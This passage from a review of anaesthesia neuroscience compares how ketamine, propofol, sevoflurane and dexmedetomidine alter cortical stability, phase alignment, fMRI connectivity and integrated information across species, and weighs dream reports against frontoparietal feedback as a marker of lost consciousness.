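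Researchers applied the method to two macaques with about 250 electrodes in prefrontal, frontal eye field, parietal and auditory cortex. Under propofol, the estimated recovery time was nearly twice as long as in the waking state, and it moved back towards the waking value after the animals opened their eyes. The change appeared in all four areas. Responses to sounds and puffs of air gave a more direct check. The puff came one second after the start of a tone. When the monkeys were awake, activity returned to its usual range before the puff, but under propofol it had not yet recovered by then.

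The researchers also simulated a possible cause. Strengthening inhibition in artificial networks made them less stable, which is surprising because inhibition might seem likely to calm a network. This result offers a link between propofol's action on GABA receptors and the recordings.

In 2026, Eisen and colleagues extended the method to ketamine and dexmedetomidine. In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, an article for MIT News, Trafton (2026) reports that the researchers gave animals one of the three drugs and recorded their brain activity while playing them tones. All three drugs destabilised the cortex. *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, the team's own paper, adds that activity took longer to recover after sensory stimuli and that the measure closely followed changes in the animals' state. Earl Miller, a senior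 author, said that from the measure alone "you can't tell which drug is being applied". Trafton gives neither the number of animals nor the size of each drug's effect, so her article does not show how closely the drugs matched.

In several studies by other research groups, anaesthesia instead appeared to move brain activity further from instability. These studies, described in *Adaptation modulates effective connectivity and network stability* (Richner, Dervinis and Lundstrom, 2026), used simpler models and refitted them about every half second. Eisen and colleagues object that, on their macaque data, such models predicted the next value less accurately than assuming no change. Their own model did better than this baseline.

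Richner and colleagues argue that frequent refitting may be necessary because neurons and synapses constantly adapt to their recent activity, which changes how strongly they affect one another. A 15-second model averages over these changes. The simulated networks used to validate it had fixed connections, so they could not test this objection. A stronger test would use networks that adapt to their recent activity.

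The measure may also partly be another way of detecting slow waves. The 2026 paper found destabilisation mainly at low frequencies and suggests that this destabilisation explains why anaesthetics increase slow activity. But a model fitted to a signal full of slow waves will tend to produce long recovery times whatever causes the waves. With ketamine, researchers could separate instability from slow waves by checking whether the cortex remains unstable after the waves have faded.

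*Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* analysed recordings from the brain surface of only one macaque. Coordinated bursts of intense activity were slightly less frequent under ketamine and about ten times less frequent under propofol. On several measures, activity under ketamine resembled that of the waking brain, but activity under propofol did not. Whether the two drugs seem to have similar effects therefore depends on which property of the activity researchers measure.

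Even if all three drugs destabilise the cortex, this differs from the common signature that Lee and colleagues proposed, which was a weaker influence of frontal cortex on parietal cortex. The propofol study found destabilisation within each area separately, including auditory cortex, and did not measure that influence.

### Waves that shift out of phase

Bardon and colleagues (2025), also working with Miller at MIT, tested whether ketamine and dexmedetomidine change the timing of brain waves in the same way. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two animals (Orenstein, 2025, *Different anesthetics, same result*). Both drugs increased phase locking, especially at low frequencies. Two waves are phase-locked if the difference between their phases stays constant, but they are aligned only if that difference is close to zero. For example, two clocks that always show times six hours apart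 are locked but not aligned.

The drugs locked the waves out of alignment within each hemisphere but made them more aligned between the left and right hemispheres. Within a hemisphere, slow waves shifted by 20 to 30 degrees across a single electrode array 2.5 mm wide. At that rate, the shift would reach 160 to 240 degrees over the 20 mm between upper and lower prefrontal cortex. That is close to the roughly 180 degrees Orenstein reports, at which one area's wave peaks when the other's is at its lowest. Miller interprets the misalignment within each hemisphere as a sign of waves travelling across the cortex.

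The distinction between locking and alignment may partly explain the conflicting findings on propofol. Coherence is high whenever the phase difference is stable, even if the waves are half a cycle apart. So frontal and parietal neurons could still fire at different times during the coherent slow waves that Ma and colleagues found. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because phase locking itself weakened with distance in Lewis and colleagues' patients.

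Bardon and colleagues' study provides little direct evidence about communication between frontal and parietal cortex, because all its electrodes were in prefrontal cortex. The greater alignment between hemispheres also complicates the claim that anaesthetics work by moving waves out of phase. If alignment helps areas share information, communication between the hemispheres should have improved. Miller responds that the hemispheres are not usually well aligned in the waking brain, so greater alignment is also a departure from normal. The pattern may therefore be a marker of anaesthesia, but the proposed mechanism remains unclear.

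By contrast, *Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness and awakening by antagonist*, a study of dexmedetomidine in monkeys, states that brain rhythms under anaesthesia appear to be unique to each drug. Both views could be correct if the drugs produce rhythms of different frequency and strength but shift their phases in similar ways.

Neither the stability study nor the phase study tested sevoflurane, and Bardon and colleagues did not test propofol. Both studies used dexmedetomidine. Many volunteers who were unresponsive under that drug have later reported experiences, as people given ketamine often do. An effect shared by ketamine and dexmedetomidine could therefore occur in people who are disconnected from their surroundings but still having experiences.

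In *Propofol, Sevoflurane, and Ketamine Induce a Reversible Increase in Delta-Gamma and Theta-Gamma*, Pal, Silverstein and colleagues (2017) used rats to compare the three drugs from the 2013 study. Each drug reversibly strengthened the coupling between the phase of slower waves and the size of gamma waves in frontal cortex. This shared effect is a change within frontal cortex and does not measure the influence of frontal cortex on parietal cortex.

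## Brain imaging across drugs and species

Electrodes inside the brain record precisely, but only from the few places where surgeons have placed them. fMRI covers the whole brain at once, including deep structures such as the thalamus. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity because active tissue draws in fresh blood. A drug can therefore disturb the measurement by acting on blood vessels instead of neurons. Propofol narrows the vessels, vapours such as sevoflurane widen them, and ketamine increases blood flow to the brain by more than the tissue needs.

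### Why most scans do not show direction

fMRI is slow. The scanners in the human and macaque studies below produced one image of the brain every 1.8 to 2.5 seconds. In Untergehrer and colleagues' EEG study, transfer between frontal and parietal cortex peaked at lags below 70 milliseconds, so dozens of such lags fit between two images. Blood flow also responds faster in some regions than in others, which means that one region's signal can rise first even if its neurons became active second.

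Most researchers use fMRI to measure functional connectivity, usually as the correlation between two regions' signals over several minutes. Correlation has no direction, so a drop in correlation between frontal and parietal cortex does not show that feedback from frontal to parietal cortex in particular has weakened. Dynamic causal modelling can estimate the direction of influence from fMRI data. Gómez and colleagues used it to study hearing under propofol, but few other researchers have used it this way.

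### Volunteers under each drug

Researchers in Liège gave ketamine to 14 healthy volunteers in a scanner, raising the concentration in steps until they stopped obeying a command to squeeze a hand. Five became too agitated to scan and one withdrew, which left eight. The main change was in the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together when people's minds wander. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and several parietal areas. Average connectivity between the medial prefrontal cortex and the rest of the network fell from 0.20 when the volunteers were awake to 0.07 when they were unresponsive. Connectivity within the visual, auditory and sensorimotor networks changed little.

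Ketamine left the executive control networks, which people use to respond to outside events, largely intact. Like the default mode network, these networks join frontal to parietal areas, so the common summary of ketamine's effect as a breakdown of frontoparietal connectivity is too broad. In an earlier study of propofol at the same university, both the default mode and the executive control networks broke down when volunteers stopped responding, while the sensory networks again remained intact. The default mode network was therefore the only one of these frontoparietal networks that both drugs disrupted.

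The Liège team acknowledge that, with only eight volunteers, they could easily have missed a moderate change in the networks that seemed intact. They also had no scans from recovery, because ketamine wears off slowly. All eight later described strange dreams, but the researchers could not tell whether these occurred during light sedation or after the volunteers had stopped responding.

The most useful scans for sevoflurane come from Munich, where researchers anaesthetised healthy young men and analysed scans from 15 of them. Functional connectivity within the primary sensory networks was relatively well preserved here too. However, the men had stopped squeezing a hand at less than 1% sevoflurane in the breath, and the main comparison was between waking and 3%. A difference between those two states may have appeared when the men stopped responding or only later.

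### Whether activity follows the brain's wiring

Researchers near Paris scanned macaques under each of the three drugs, in the closest imaging counterpart to the three-drug EEG study. They started from the idea that in a waking brain, two areas can be active together at one moment and not at the next, whether or not nerve fibres connect them directly. If anaesthesia removes this flexibility, the areas that remain correlated should mostly be those with strong direct connections.

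The team divided the cortex into 82 areas and calculated the correlation between the activity of every pair within an 84-second window, which they moved along each 20-minute scan one image at a time. A computer sorted the resulting patterns into seven types. The team then ranked the types from 1 to 7 by how closely each matched a map of the macaque brain's nerve fibres.

| Condition | Average rank (7 = closest to the wiring) |
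|---|---|
| Awake | 3.58 |
| Ketamine | 6.10 |
| Moderate propofol | 6.15 |
| Deep propofol | 6.16 |
| Moderate sevoflurane | 5.10 |
| Deep sevoflurane | 5.81 |

All three drugs made patterns of brain activity more closely resemble the brain's anatomical wiring. With propofol, this shift was already complete at the moderate dose. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2025), which re-used the scans, reports that monkeys at that dose scored 4 out of 11 on an arousal scale, compared with 0 under deep anaesthesia. The resemblance between activity and wiring therefore did not distinguish a monkey that still reacted to some stimuli from one that reacted to none.

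The ketamine comparison is weaker than it appears in the table. Three monkeys received ketamine and three provided waking scans, but only one monkey was in both groups, so differences between animals could account for part of the change. The same was true of sevoflurane, and those monkeys had also received ketamine to induce anesthesia, at least 80 minutes before the scan.

The score depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their size, so a close match to the wiring also does not mean that frontal-parietal links have weakened. For example, if four pairs of areas have connections of strength 3, 2, 1 and 0, correlations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 match this wiring perfectly, and so do correlations half as large. In a separate analysis, the team did find weaker correlations between several frontal, parietal and cingulate areas under anaesthesia, but correlations within the prefrontal cortex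 grew stronger.

The result partly supports Ding and colleagues' explanation of why Ma and colleagues found stronger coupling between two eye-movement areas under propofol. Those areas have dense direct connections, so their coupling should persist if activity comes to follow anatomical connections more closely. But one of the two, the frontal eye field, was among the areas whose fMRI correlations with other regions fell.

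### Integrated information in four mammals

Correlation can be high when two regions merely duplicate each other. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, wanted a measure of what two regions do together that neither does alone. They began with how much the past of both regions reveals about the future of both, and subtracted what each region's past reveals about its own future. An early version of this calculation, from 2008, was:

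Φ₂₀₀₈ = I(past of X and Y; future of X and Y) − I(past of X; future of X) − I(past of Y; future of Y)

Here I(a; b) is the number of bits that a provides about b. The formula goes wrong when the regions duplicate each other. Suppose that X and Y always hold the same bit and never change. Their joint past provides 1 bit about their joint future, but each region also provides that bit about itself, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The formula has subtracted the same bit twice. The revised measure, Φᵣ, adds back the information that both regions hold and keep holding:

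Φᵣ = Φ₂₀₀₈ + persistent shared information

The score for the two duplicates is now zero, as it should be for regions that add nothing to each other.

Φᵣ doesn't measure the direction of influence. If X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y copies each toss one step later, Φᵣ is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit if X and Y swap roles. Losing feedback would lower Φᵣ, but so would losing an equal amount of feedforward influence.

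Φᵣ also differs from the quantity that integrated information theory now identifies with consciousness. In current versions of the theory, that quantity depends on what a system in its present state could cause. Calculating it requires knowing how the system would behave from every possible state, whereas Φᵣ uses only the activity recorded by a scanner. Luppi and colleagues also calculated Φᵣ for pairs of regions and averaged the results, so the published values do not measure the brain as a single system.

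Average Φᵣ fell in humans under sevoflurane and rose again when they recovered. It fell in macaques under ketamine, propofol and sevoflurane, and in marmosets under propofol, sevoflurane and isoflurane. In mice it fell under the vapour halothane, but not significantly under isoflurane combined with the sedative medetomidine. The fall in those mice became significant when the researchers compared groups of three regions instead of single regions.

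The largest losses of integrated information were in visual cortex and in the areas for touch and movement, although frontal and parietal association areas also lost some. Luppi and colleagues reconcile this with the human studies, in which sensory networks survived, by arguing that ordinary correlation mostly reflects duplicated information. Two visual areas that increasingly carried the same information could stay highly correlated while their Φᵣ fell. Even so, the pattern of losses means that the shared effect of the drugs is not centred on frontal-parietal communication.

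The team compared Φᵣ with measures closer to the one in the three-drug EEG study. One of these, the sum of transfer entropy in both directions over all pairs of regions, did not change significantly in macaques under any of the three drugs. Perhaps fMRI is too slow to detect the transfer that EEG detects, or perhaps losses in some pairs cancelled gains in others. Another measure, the amount by which transfer in one direction exceeds transfer in the other, fell under anaesthesia across the species. This is the closest parallel in the imaging studies to the EEG finding that feedback loses its dominance. But the measure gives only the size of the imbalance, so it cannot show whether feedback was the direction that weakened relative to the other.

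In macaque scans that included waking, propofol anaesthesia and arousal by electrical stimulation of the thalamus, Φᵣ tracked arousal better than the alternatives did. A model with four measures explained 57% of the variation in arousal. Φᵣ accounted for 51% of that explained portion, or about 29% of the total variation.

Luppi and colleagues also looked for a cellular explanation for the loss of Φᵣ. Of 81 genes, *PVALB*, which marks a class of inhibitory interneurons, had the distribution across the cortex that best matched this loss. In computer models, adding inhibition in proportion to this gene lowered Φᵣ more than the same amount of inhibition arranged at random, but only by about 2 to 7%. The explanation fits propofol and sevoflurane better than ketamine. Most cells with this marker are fast-spiking interneurons, which ketamine is thought to quieten, and the macaque data for the gene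 comparison came from animals given propofol.

### A shared profile from humans to nematodes

The 2025 paper by Luppi and colleagues covered the same four mammals and added the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that the version *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026 also included zebrafish, but it does not name the drug they received. The numbers below come from the 2025 version.

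| Species | Number | Drugs | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 15 | Sevoflurane | fMRI |
| Macaques | 5 | Ketamine, propofol, sevoflurane | fMRI |
| Marmosets | 4 | Propofol, sevoflurane, isoflurane | fMRI |
| Mice | 43 | Halothane, medetomidine with isoflurane | fMRI |
| Nematodes | 10 | Isoflurane | Calcium imaging |

In calcium imaging, genetically modified neurons light up when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active. A second group of macaques received propofol, with and without stimulation of the thalamus.

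The researchers calculated 6,958 properties of the signal from each brain region or neuron, rather than choosing one measure in advance. Of these, 541 changed in the same direction in all 14 comparisons between waking and anaesthesia. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, about one property would have been expected to do so. In a commentary on the published version, the anaesthetists George Mashour and Zirui Huang called the probability of such agreement by chance "vanishingly small".

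The coin-toss comparison exaggerates the evidence. Many of the properties are near-duplicates, so if one changes consistently, dozens of others will too. The comparisons also overlap, because the researchers compared all three drugs in the first group of macaques with the same waking scans. The agreement between such different animals is still striking, but the 541 findings are not independent. Only one of the 14 comparisons involved ketamine.

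Most of the shared changes mean that a region's future activity is harder to predict from its past activity under anaesthesia. Signals in different regions also became less synchronised. To find a possible cause, Luppi and colleagues simulated a human brain and weakened every connection between regions by about 6%. All 13 of the properties they were trying to reproduce changed in the same direction as under anaesthesia. Because the weakening was uniform, a selective loss of feedback is not needed to produce these changes.

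### Shorter or longer timescales

One of the shared changes, in regions' intrinsic timescales, seems to contradict the electrode studies. A region's intrinsic timescale describes how long its activity stays similar to itself. Luppi and colleagues calculated it by correlating each signal with itself at successive delays, adding the correlations until they reached zero, and multiplying the sum by the time between images. If the correlations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the images are two seconds apart, the timescale is 2 seconds. If the correlations are only 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.8 seconds.

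Luppi and colleagues found that intrinsic timescales became shorter under anaesthesia in all five species. Eisen and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in macaques, found that activity took longer to return to normal after a disturbance. *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics* reports that the signal also stayed similar to itself for longer after a stimulus under propofol, ketamine and dexmedetomidine. The two teams use opposite changes to explain the same failure. Luppi and colleagues argue that a stimulus has little effect because the activity it causes fades too soon, whereas Eisen and colleagues argue that the cortex is disrupted because this activity takes too long to settle.

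Luppi and colleagues answer that the methods measure different timescales. Electrodes record changes over milliseconds, while their own recordings sampled activity at most once every half second. They show that the same signal can look slower when sampled quickly and faster when sampled slowly.

Suppose that half of the variation in a waking signal is brief, with a time constant of 0.05 seconds (the time in which its correlation with itself falls to 37%), and the other half is very slow, with a time constant of 10 seconds. Suppose also that under anaesthesia, slow waves with a time constant of 0.5 seconds make up 90% of the variation, and the very slow part shrinks to 10%. The signal's correlation with itself would then rise from 0.56 to 0.84 at a delay of 0.1 seconds, but fall from 0.41 to 0.10 at a delay of two seconds. Electrodes, which pick up fast changes, would therefore show activity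 that lasts longer under anaesthesia, while fMRI, which picks up only slower ones, would show activity that fades sooner.

The findings therefore need not conflict, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference. The studies also differ in other ways, as some of the electrode evidence comes from responses to stimuli, while the fMRI timescales come from brains at rest. Researchers could test the explanation directly with existing data, because the Munich and Paris teams both recorded EEG during their scans. This would let them calculate fast and slow timescales from the same brains at the same moments. If the explanation is right, the fast timescales should lengthen and the slow ones should shorten. Until someone does this test, neither change alone can explain why an anaesthetised brain fails to process a stimulus.

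### What an effect shared with a nematode can mean

Including the nematode *C. elegans* is useful because it has no blood vessels, so a drug's effect on blood flow cannot explain a change that appears in both nematodes and people. But *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and no cortex, so a change it shares with anaesthetised people cannot be a loss of influence from frontal to parietal cortex.

A general weakening of communication between neurons might still reduce frontal-to-parietal feedback in people, as one effect among many. This would explain why feedback falls under drugs as different as ketamine and propofol. But feedback could then be weaker in every anaesthetised patient even if another of these effects was what stopped patients responding. Mashour, who helped to propose the frontal-parietal signature, now describes the common pathway of anaesthesia more broadly. In the commentary,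 which Cockerill quotes, he and Huang call it "spatiotemporal isolation of local neural activity".

The comparison does not single out consciousness either. In every species, the researchers observed a loss of responses to the environment. Nobody knows whether a nematode experiences anything. If it does not, the same changes can occur in an animal without consciousness, and if it does, the recordings still do not show whether its experience stopped or only its movements. Cockerill suggests that the findings may have implications for animal consciousness, but that inference assumes that the shared profile marks consciousness. She also notes that general anaesthetics affect plants and single-celled paramecia, which have no neurons, so losing responsiveness under these drugs does not require a nervous system.

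Ketamine offers a better test than another distant species would. The macaques on ketamine showed the shared profile when they no longer reacted to any stimulus, a state in which people on the drug may still be dreaming. If people show the same profile while they dream, the profile accompanies disconnection from the surroundings, not loss of experience. Researchers could first look for it in the eight Liège volunteers' scans, but a firm answer would require waking people from ketamine and immediately asking what they had experienced.

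## What people report under the three drugs

Weaker feedback could accompany the loss of experience, the loss of contact with the surroundings, or simply the presence of the drug. Some states separate these possibilities. Someone awake on a low dose of ketamine still has experiences and can answer questions. A patient who dreams during an operation has experiences but has lost contact with the surroundings. A few anaesthetised patients keep contact and follow commands. If weaker feedback accompanies lost experience, dreamers should not show it. If it accompanies lost contact, dreamers should show it and patients who follow commands should not. If it depends only on the drug, feedback should weaken as the dose rises, whatever the person experiences.

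### People who stay awake on ketamine

According to Chauhan and Khan, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine relieves pain, 0.5 to 1 mg/kg makes people feel detached from their bodies and surroundings, and 1 to 2 mg/kg makes them unresponsive. These ranges overlap and vary between people. Two low-dose studies with two authors in common used dynamic causal modelling to estimate how frontal and parietal cortex influence each other, but found different changes.

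Muthukumaraswamy, Shaw and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that Subanesthetic Doses of Ketamine Cause Sustained Disruptions*, studied 25 men with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields produced by currents in neurons. In their model, frontal and parietal cortex influence each other through two kinds of glutamate receptor: NMDA, which ketamine blocks, and AMPA, which carries most fast excitation. The estimated frontal-to-parietal influence through both receptors fell. The influence through AMPA receptors stayed low for up to 50 minutes after the infusion ended, when the men's perceptual distortions had gone. Frontal-to-parietal influence can therefore be weaker than usual in someone who is awake and no longer notices anything odd.

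Sumner, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophysiological evidence that frontoparietal connectivity and GABA-A receptor changes underpin the antidepressant response*, gave ketamine to 30 patients with depression. Each received 0.25 mg/kg quickly, then 0.25 mg/kg per hour for 45 minutes, about 0.44 mg/kg in all. The researchers recorded EEG while the patients lay in a scanner with their eyes open, and had usable data from 27 of them. Parietal-to-frontal influence through AMPA receptors rose (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple tests), but frontal-to-parietal influence through them did not change significantly (p = 0.39). Influence through NMDA receptors did not change significantly in either direction. Healthy young men given the same infusion showed the same pattern, although their change in frontal-to-parietal influence was close to significant before correction (p = 0.052).

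Feedback fell in one study and feedforward influence rose in the other, so in both the balance shifted away from feedback. Sumner and colleagues write that ketamine "consistently changes" frontoparietal connections, which is true only if the direction of the change doesn't matter.

Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. The 2024 model included the thalamus, which the earlier type of model left out. The 2015 analysis also included a term that biased the fitted strengths towards changing in a given direction. Sumner and colleagues deliberately avoided this, so their result is less likely to reflect what the researchers expected. However, they compared recordings from before and during ketamine without modelling the placebo session, so time spent in the scanner could have contributed to the result. This problem would affect both groups of volunteers in the 2024 study.

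Among the 2024 patients, those with larger rises in parietal-to-frontal influence improved less by the next day. But in an earlier analysis of the same patients, those who described more intense feelings of unity, spirituality and insight improved more. This suggests that a large change in connectivity did not require an intense experience.

Undirected measures give mixed results on whether ketamine raises or lowers connectivity. Kotoula, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Resting-state connectivity studies as a marker of the acute and delayed effects*, reviewed 15 fMRI studies of healthy volunteers and concluded that low-dose ketamine increases connectivity during or soon after the infusion. In *Species-conserved reconfigurations of brain network topology induced by ketamine*, about 70% of the regions with strengthened links were frontal or parietal. *The Effect of Ketamine on Electrophysiological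 Connectivity in Major Depressive Disorder* used MEG and found that ketamine generally lowered connectivity in the theta, alpha and beta bands. fMRI measures a much slower signal than MEG, so the two methods need not agree.

Vlisides, Bel-Bahar and colleagues (2017) followed the same people from sedation to anaesthesia in *Neurophysiologic Correlates of Ketamine Sedation and Anesthesia*. Ten healthy volunteers received 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine over 40 minutes and later a rapid injection of 1.5 mg/kg, with no other sedative. The researchers recorded EEG from 128 electrodes and used the directed phase lag index to test whether frontal alpha waves led posterior ones. This lead was weakest during anaesthesia. Meanwhile, theta waves at the front and back of the head became more closely locked in phase, so not every form of coupling between the two regions weakened.

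The volunteers' results fit both a dose effect and a threshold below which feedback is too weak to keep a person in contact with their surroundings. These explanations are hard to separate because the volunteers received the low dose slowly and the high dose quickly, a flaw that Chauhan and Khan point out in most of the literature. Part of the difference between "sedation" and "anaesthesia" may therefore come from the speed of delivery.

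### How often people report dreams

When people stop responding, the main evidence about what they experience is what they say afterwards. Sikka and colleagues collected 157 studies of dreaming under anaesthesia, published between 1921 and 2024, with a total of 87,866 participants. The table gives the lowest and highest share of people who recalled a dream in any study. It includes dexmedetomidine because much of the evidence on connectivity and dreaming comes from that drug.

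| Drug | Patients | Volunteers in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% |
| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% |
| Sevoflurane | 0–60% for anaesthetic vapours as a group, mostly 3–8% | 11–60% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3–41% | 36–93% |

Every clinical study with a rate of 65% or more used ketamine or a close relative, etoxadrol. The content of the reports also differs. People on ketamine often describe floating, leaving their bodies or entering unearthly places, while propofol dreams tend to be simple and static, and are commonly about family, holidays and work.

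The share of people who report dreaming varies so widely between studies that the drug cannot be the only influence. Radek and colleagues (2021) found dream reports in 44% of volunteers on S-ketamine (one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms), about 30% on propofol and 11% on sevoflurane, but the differences were not statistically significant. Noreika and colleagues (2011) also found a rate of about 30% for propofol, but 60% for sevoflurane.

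The largest clinical studies found dreams in only 3 to 8% of patients, while experiments often found them in 40 to 80% of volunteers. Sikka and colleagues think that patients dream about as often as volunteers but forget more of their dreams. An experimenter usually gives one drug, wakes the volunteer in a quiet room and asks about dreams immediately. A surgical patient receives several drugs, some of which impair memory, and wakes to noise, pain and nurses' questions. Only about a fifth of the clinical studies interviewed patients immediately after they woke, and nearly a quarter waited more than 24 hours. In two studies that compared interview times, patients recalled more dreams when asked as soon as the breathing tube came out than later in the recovery room.

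Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because volunteers are often under lighter anaesthesia. In one S-ketamine experiment, 25% of participants reported awareness of their surroundings, as did 23% in one dexmedetomidine experiment. Expectation may also matter, since volunteers learn from the consent form that the researchers are interested in dreams. In three of four clinical studies, patients recalled more dreams if someone suggested a pleasant subject, such as a favourite place, before the anaesthetic. Sikka and colleagues combined suggestion with propofol, a gentle awakening and an immediate interview, and 93% of their patients recalled a dream.

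Suggestion might make people dream more, remember more or report more, so the 93% is a poor estimate of how often people dream in ordinary surgery. The 3% from a large trial is no better an estimate of how many had an experience.

### When the dreams happen

A dream report does not show that the person was dreaming while the drug was at full strength. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* argues that Noreika and colleagues raised the drug concentration gradually, so their volunteers might have had the experiences they reported while the concentration was still very low. Patients may also dream mainly as they wake up.

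Recordings from one clinical study give this some support. Leslie and colleagues (2009) found that patients who later reported dreams had more activity at 30 Hz in the minutes before they woke, and fewer of the alpha-like bursts called spindles. Their brains may have been closer to waking when the dreams occurred.

Other evidence counts against the idea that dreams need light anaesthesia. In four clinical studies, patients with lower depth-monitor scores (deeper anaesthesia) recalled more dreams, and seven others found no significant link between score and dream recall. If dreams occurred mainly when the anaesthetic was too weak, dreamers should have had higher scores. However, these scores describe the operation as a whole, so a patient who was deeply anaesthetised for two hours could still have dreamed in the last few minutes.

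The doubt about timing matters most for ketamine. In the surgical patients who received 2 mg/kg, the EEG recordings ended five minutes after the patients stopped responding. People report dreams after they recover, which can take much longer. In one experiment, none of the 20 participants on S-ketamine could give an interview straight after the infusion because the drug's effects lasted too long. A person who describes a vivid hallucination an hour later may have had it in the first five minutes or later, perhaps as she was beginning to respond again.

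A dream that people report after anesthesia may have arisen while they were waking up. Waking them quickly and asking only about the moments before leaves less time for such a dream, but doesn't rule one out. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* used this method with propofol and dexmedetomidine.

### Dreaming compared with no experience

Casey and colleagues (2022) repeatedly woke volunteers who were asleep or sedated with dexmedetomidine or propofol. Each time, they asked what the person had just been experiencing and analysed EEG from 256 electrodes over the last 20 seconds before the awakening. Casey (2023) explains in *Disentangling Disconnection and Unconsciousness* that these reports let the team compare connected experience with dreaming, and dreaming with no experience at all.

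In the 2022 analysis of brain rhythms, dreamers had more slow-wave activity near the frontal midline and less gamma activity in frontal and temporal areas than people who were aware of their surroundings. People who reported no experience had less beta activity relative to delta than dreamers did, mainly in the cingulate cortex and part of the left parietal cortex.

The result about feedback comes from a second analysis of the same recordings, which Casey and colleagues published in 2024. They tested ten existing EEG measures, including normalised symbolic transfer entropy, the measure from the three-drug study. According to Sikka and colleagues' summary, front-to-back transfer was lower in dreamers than in people aware of their surroundings, under both dexmedetomidine and propofol. It did not differ detectably between dreamers and people with no experience. Of the ten measures, it was the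 most consistent marker of lost contact with the surroundings.

Two other measures revealed a difference between dreaming and no experience that front-to-back transfer did not. One was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply power falls from low to high frequencies. The fall was steeper when people reported no experience. The other was permutation entropy, which describes how varied the rank orders of successive values in a signal are. For three successive values, it is 2.58 bits if all six possible orders are equally common, and 1 bit if only steady rises and steady falls occur, equally often.

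Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Casey lists the small sample of propofol and sleep recordings among the project's limitations, and 20 seconds is a short stretch for estimating transfer entropy. Forgotten dreams could also have made a real difference look smaller. If feedback were 20% lower without experience than in dreaming, but 40% of the people who reported nothing had dreamt and forgotten, the measured difference would be only 12%. However, forgotten dreams would also have shrunk the differences in permutation entropy and spectral exponent, which the researchers still detected.

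Casey also describes a chemical explanation for how contact and experience could occur separately. Researchers have proposed that noradrenaline mainly supports contact with the surroundings and acetylcholine mainly supports experience. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the brainstem neurons that release noradrenaline are almost silent while the acetylcholine system stays active. People report dreams after 77% of awakenings from REM sleep, compared with 34% from non-REM sleep, when acetylcholine activity is lower. Scopolamine, which blocks some acetylcholine receptors, appears to prevent dreaming under propofol, but it also impairs memory, so it may only stop people from recalling their dreams.

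### Patients who can answer during anaesthesia

The isolated forearm test keeps the muscle relaxant out of one hand, so a patient can squeeze as soon as she hears a command and does not have to remember it later. The response rates quoted earlier come from patients of widely different ages who received different anaesthetics. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz and colleagues (2023) tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40, of whom 37 (11%) responded shortly after the breathing tube went in. Women responded more often than men (13% against 6%). Patients who received anaesthetic continuously between losing responsiveness and having the tube inserted were less likely to respond, which suggests that some of the others had begun to wake as the first injection wore off.

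The researchers also read the patients a nonsense statement, to check whether they were squeezing in answer to the command. Thirteen patients squeezed only after the real command and four only after the nonsense. Some squeezes were therefore probably reflexes or responses to the sound of a voice, but more patients responded to the command than to the nonsense.

Squeezing a hand on command is good evidence of connected consciousness. A patient who doesn't respond could be in any of several states, so the test gives only a minimum rate of awareness of the surroundings and doesn't measure how many patients dream.

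Comparing patients who squeeze with patients who do not, at the same dose of the same drug, could still test whether feedback indicates contact. If it does, the patients who squeeze should have stronger feedback. At a response rate of 11%, a study would need about 270 young adults to include 30 who squeeze.

### Whether feedback marks contact

These reports undermine the proposal that weaker feedback is a common signature of lost consciousness. Feedback fell in the surgical patients on ketamine, and many people who have been unresponsive on ketamine describe experiences afterwards. If those experiences occurred while feedback was low, low feedback cannot show that experience has stopped. This is uncertain for ketamine, because the EEG recordings and the dream reports come from different people and perhaps from different phases of the drug's action. The evidence for propofol is more direct,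 because Casey and colleagues compared volunteers' reports with the EEG from just before each awakening and found low front-to-back transfer in people who had been dreaming.

Supporters of the frontoparietal signature can keep it without claiming that it marks the loss of consciousness. *Electroencephalographic signatures of consciousness* (2024), a commentary in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, argues that measures of lost frontoparietal connectivity detect the loss of perceptual contact with the outside world, and that a further drop in the complexity of the EEG marks the loss of experience. Detecting the loss of perceptual contact would still be useful in surgery, because patients and anaesthetists mainly want to prevent awareness of the operation, and Sikka and colleagues found that patients mostly describe their dreams as pleasant.

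The revised claim also explains why the three drugs looked alike, since a high enough dose of any of them makes a patient unaware of her surroundings, whether or not she dreams. But extending the claim from propofol to the other two drugs is an inference, because Casey and colleagues did not test ketamine or sevoflurane.

Another experiment by the same group complicates the revised claim. Casey and colleagues played tones to volunteers on dexmedetomidine, most of them identical and a few different, and fitted a dynamic causal model to the responses in temporal and frontal cortex. The brain responded differently to the odd tones when volunteers were connected, but when they were disconnected it responded alike to both kinds, as if the familiar tones were surprising too. During the familiar tones, every feedback connection in the model was stronger in disconnected volunteers than in connected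 ones, while a feedforward connection from left temporal to left frontal cortex was weaker. Disconnection therefore does not weaken feedback everywhere. The model had no parietal area, so this finding does not directly contradict the transfer entropy result, and Casey's dissertation lists the role of feedback in disconnection as a question for future work.

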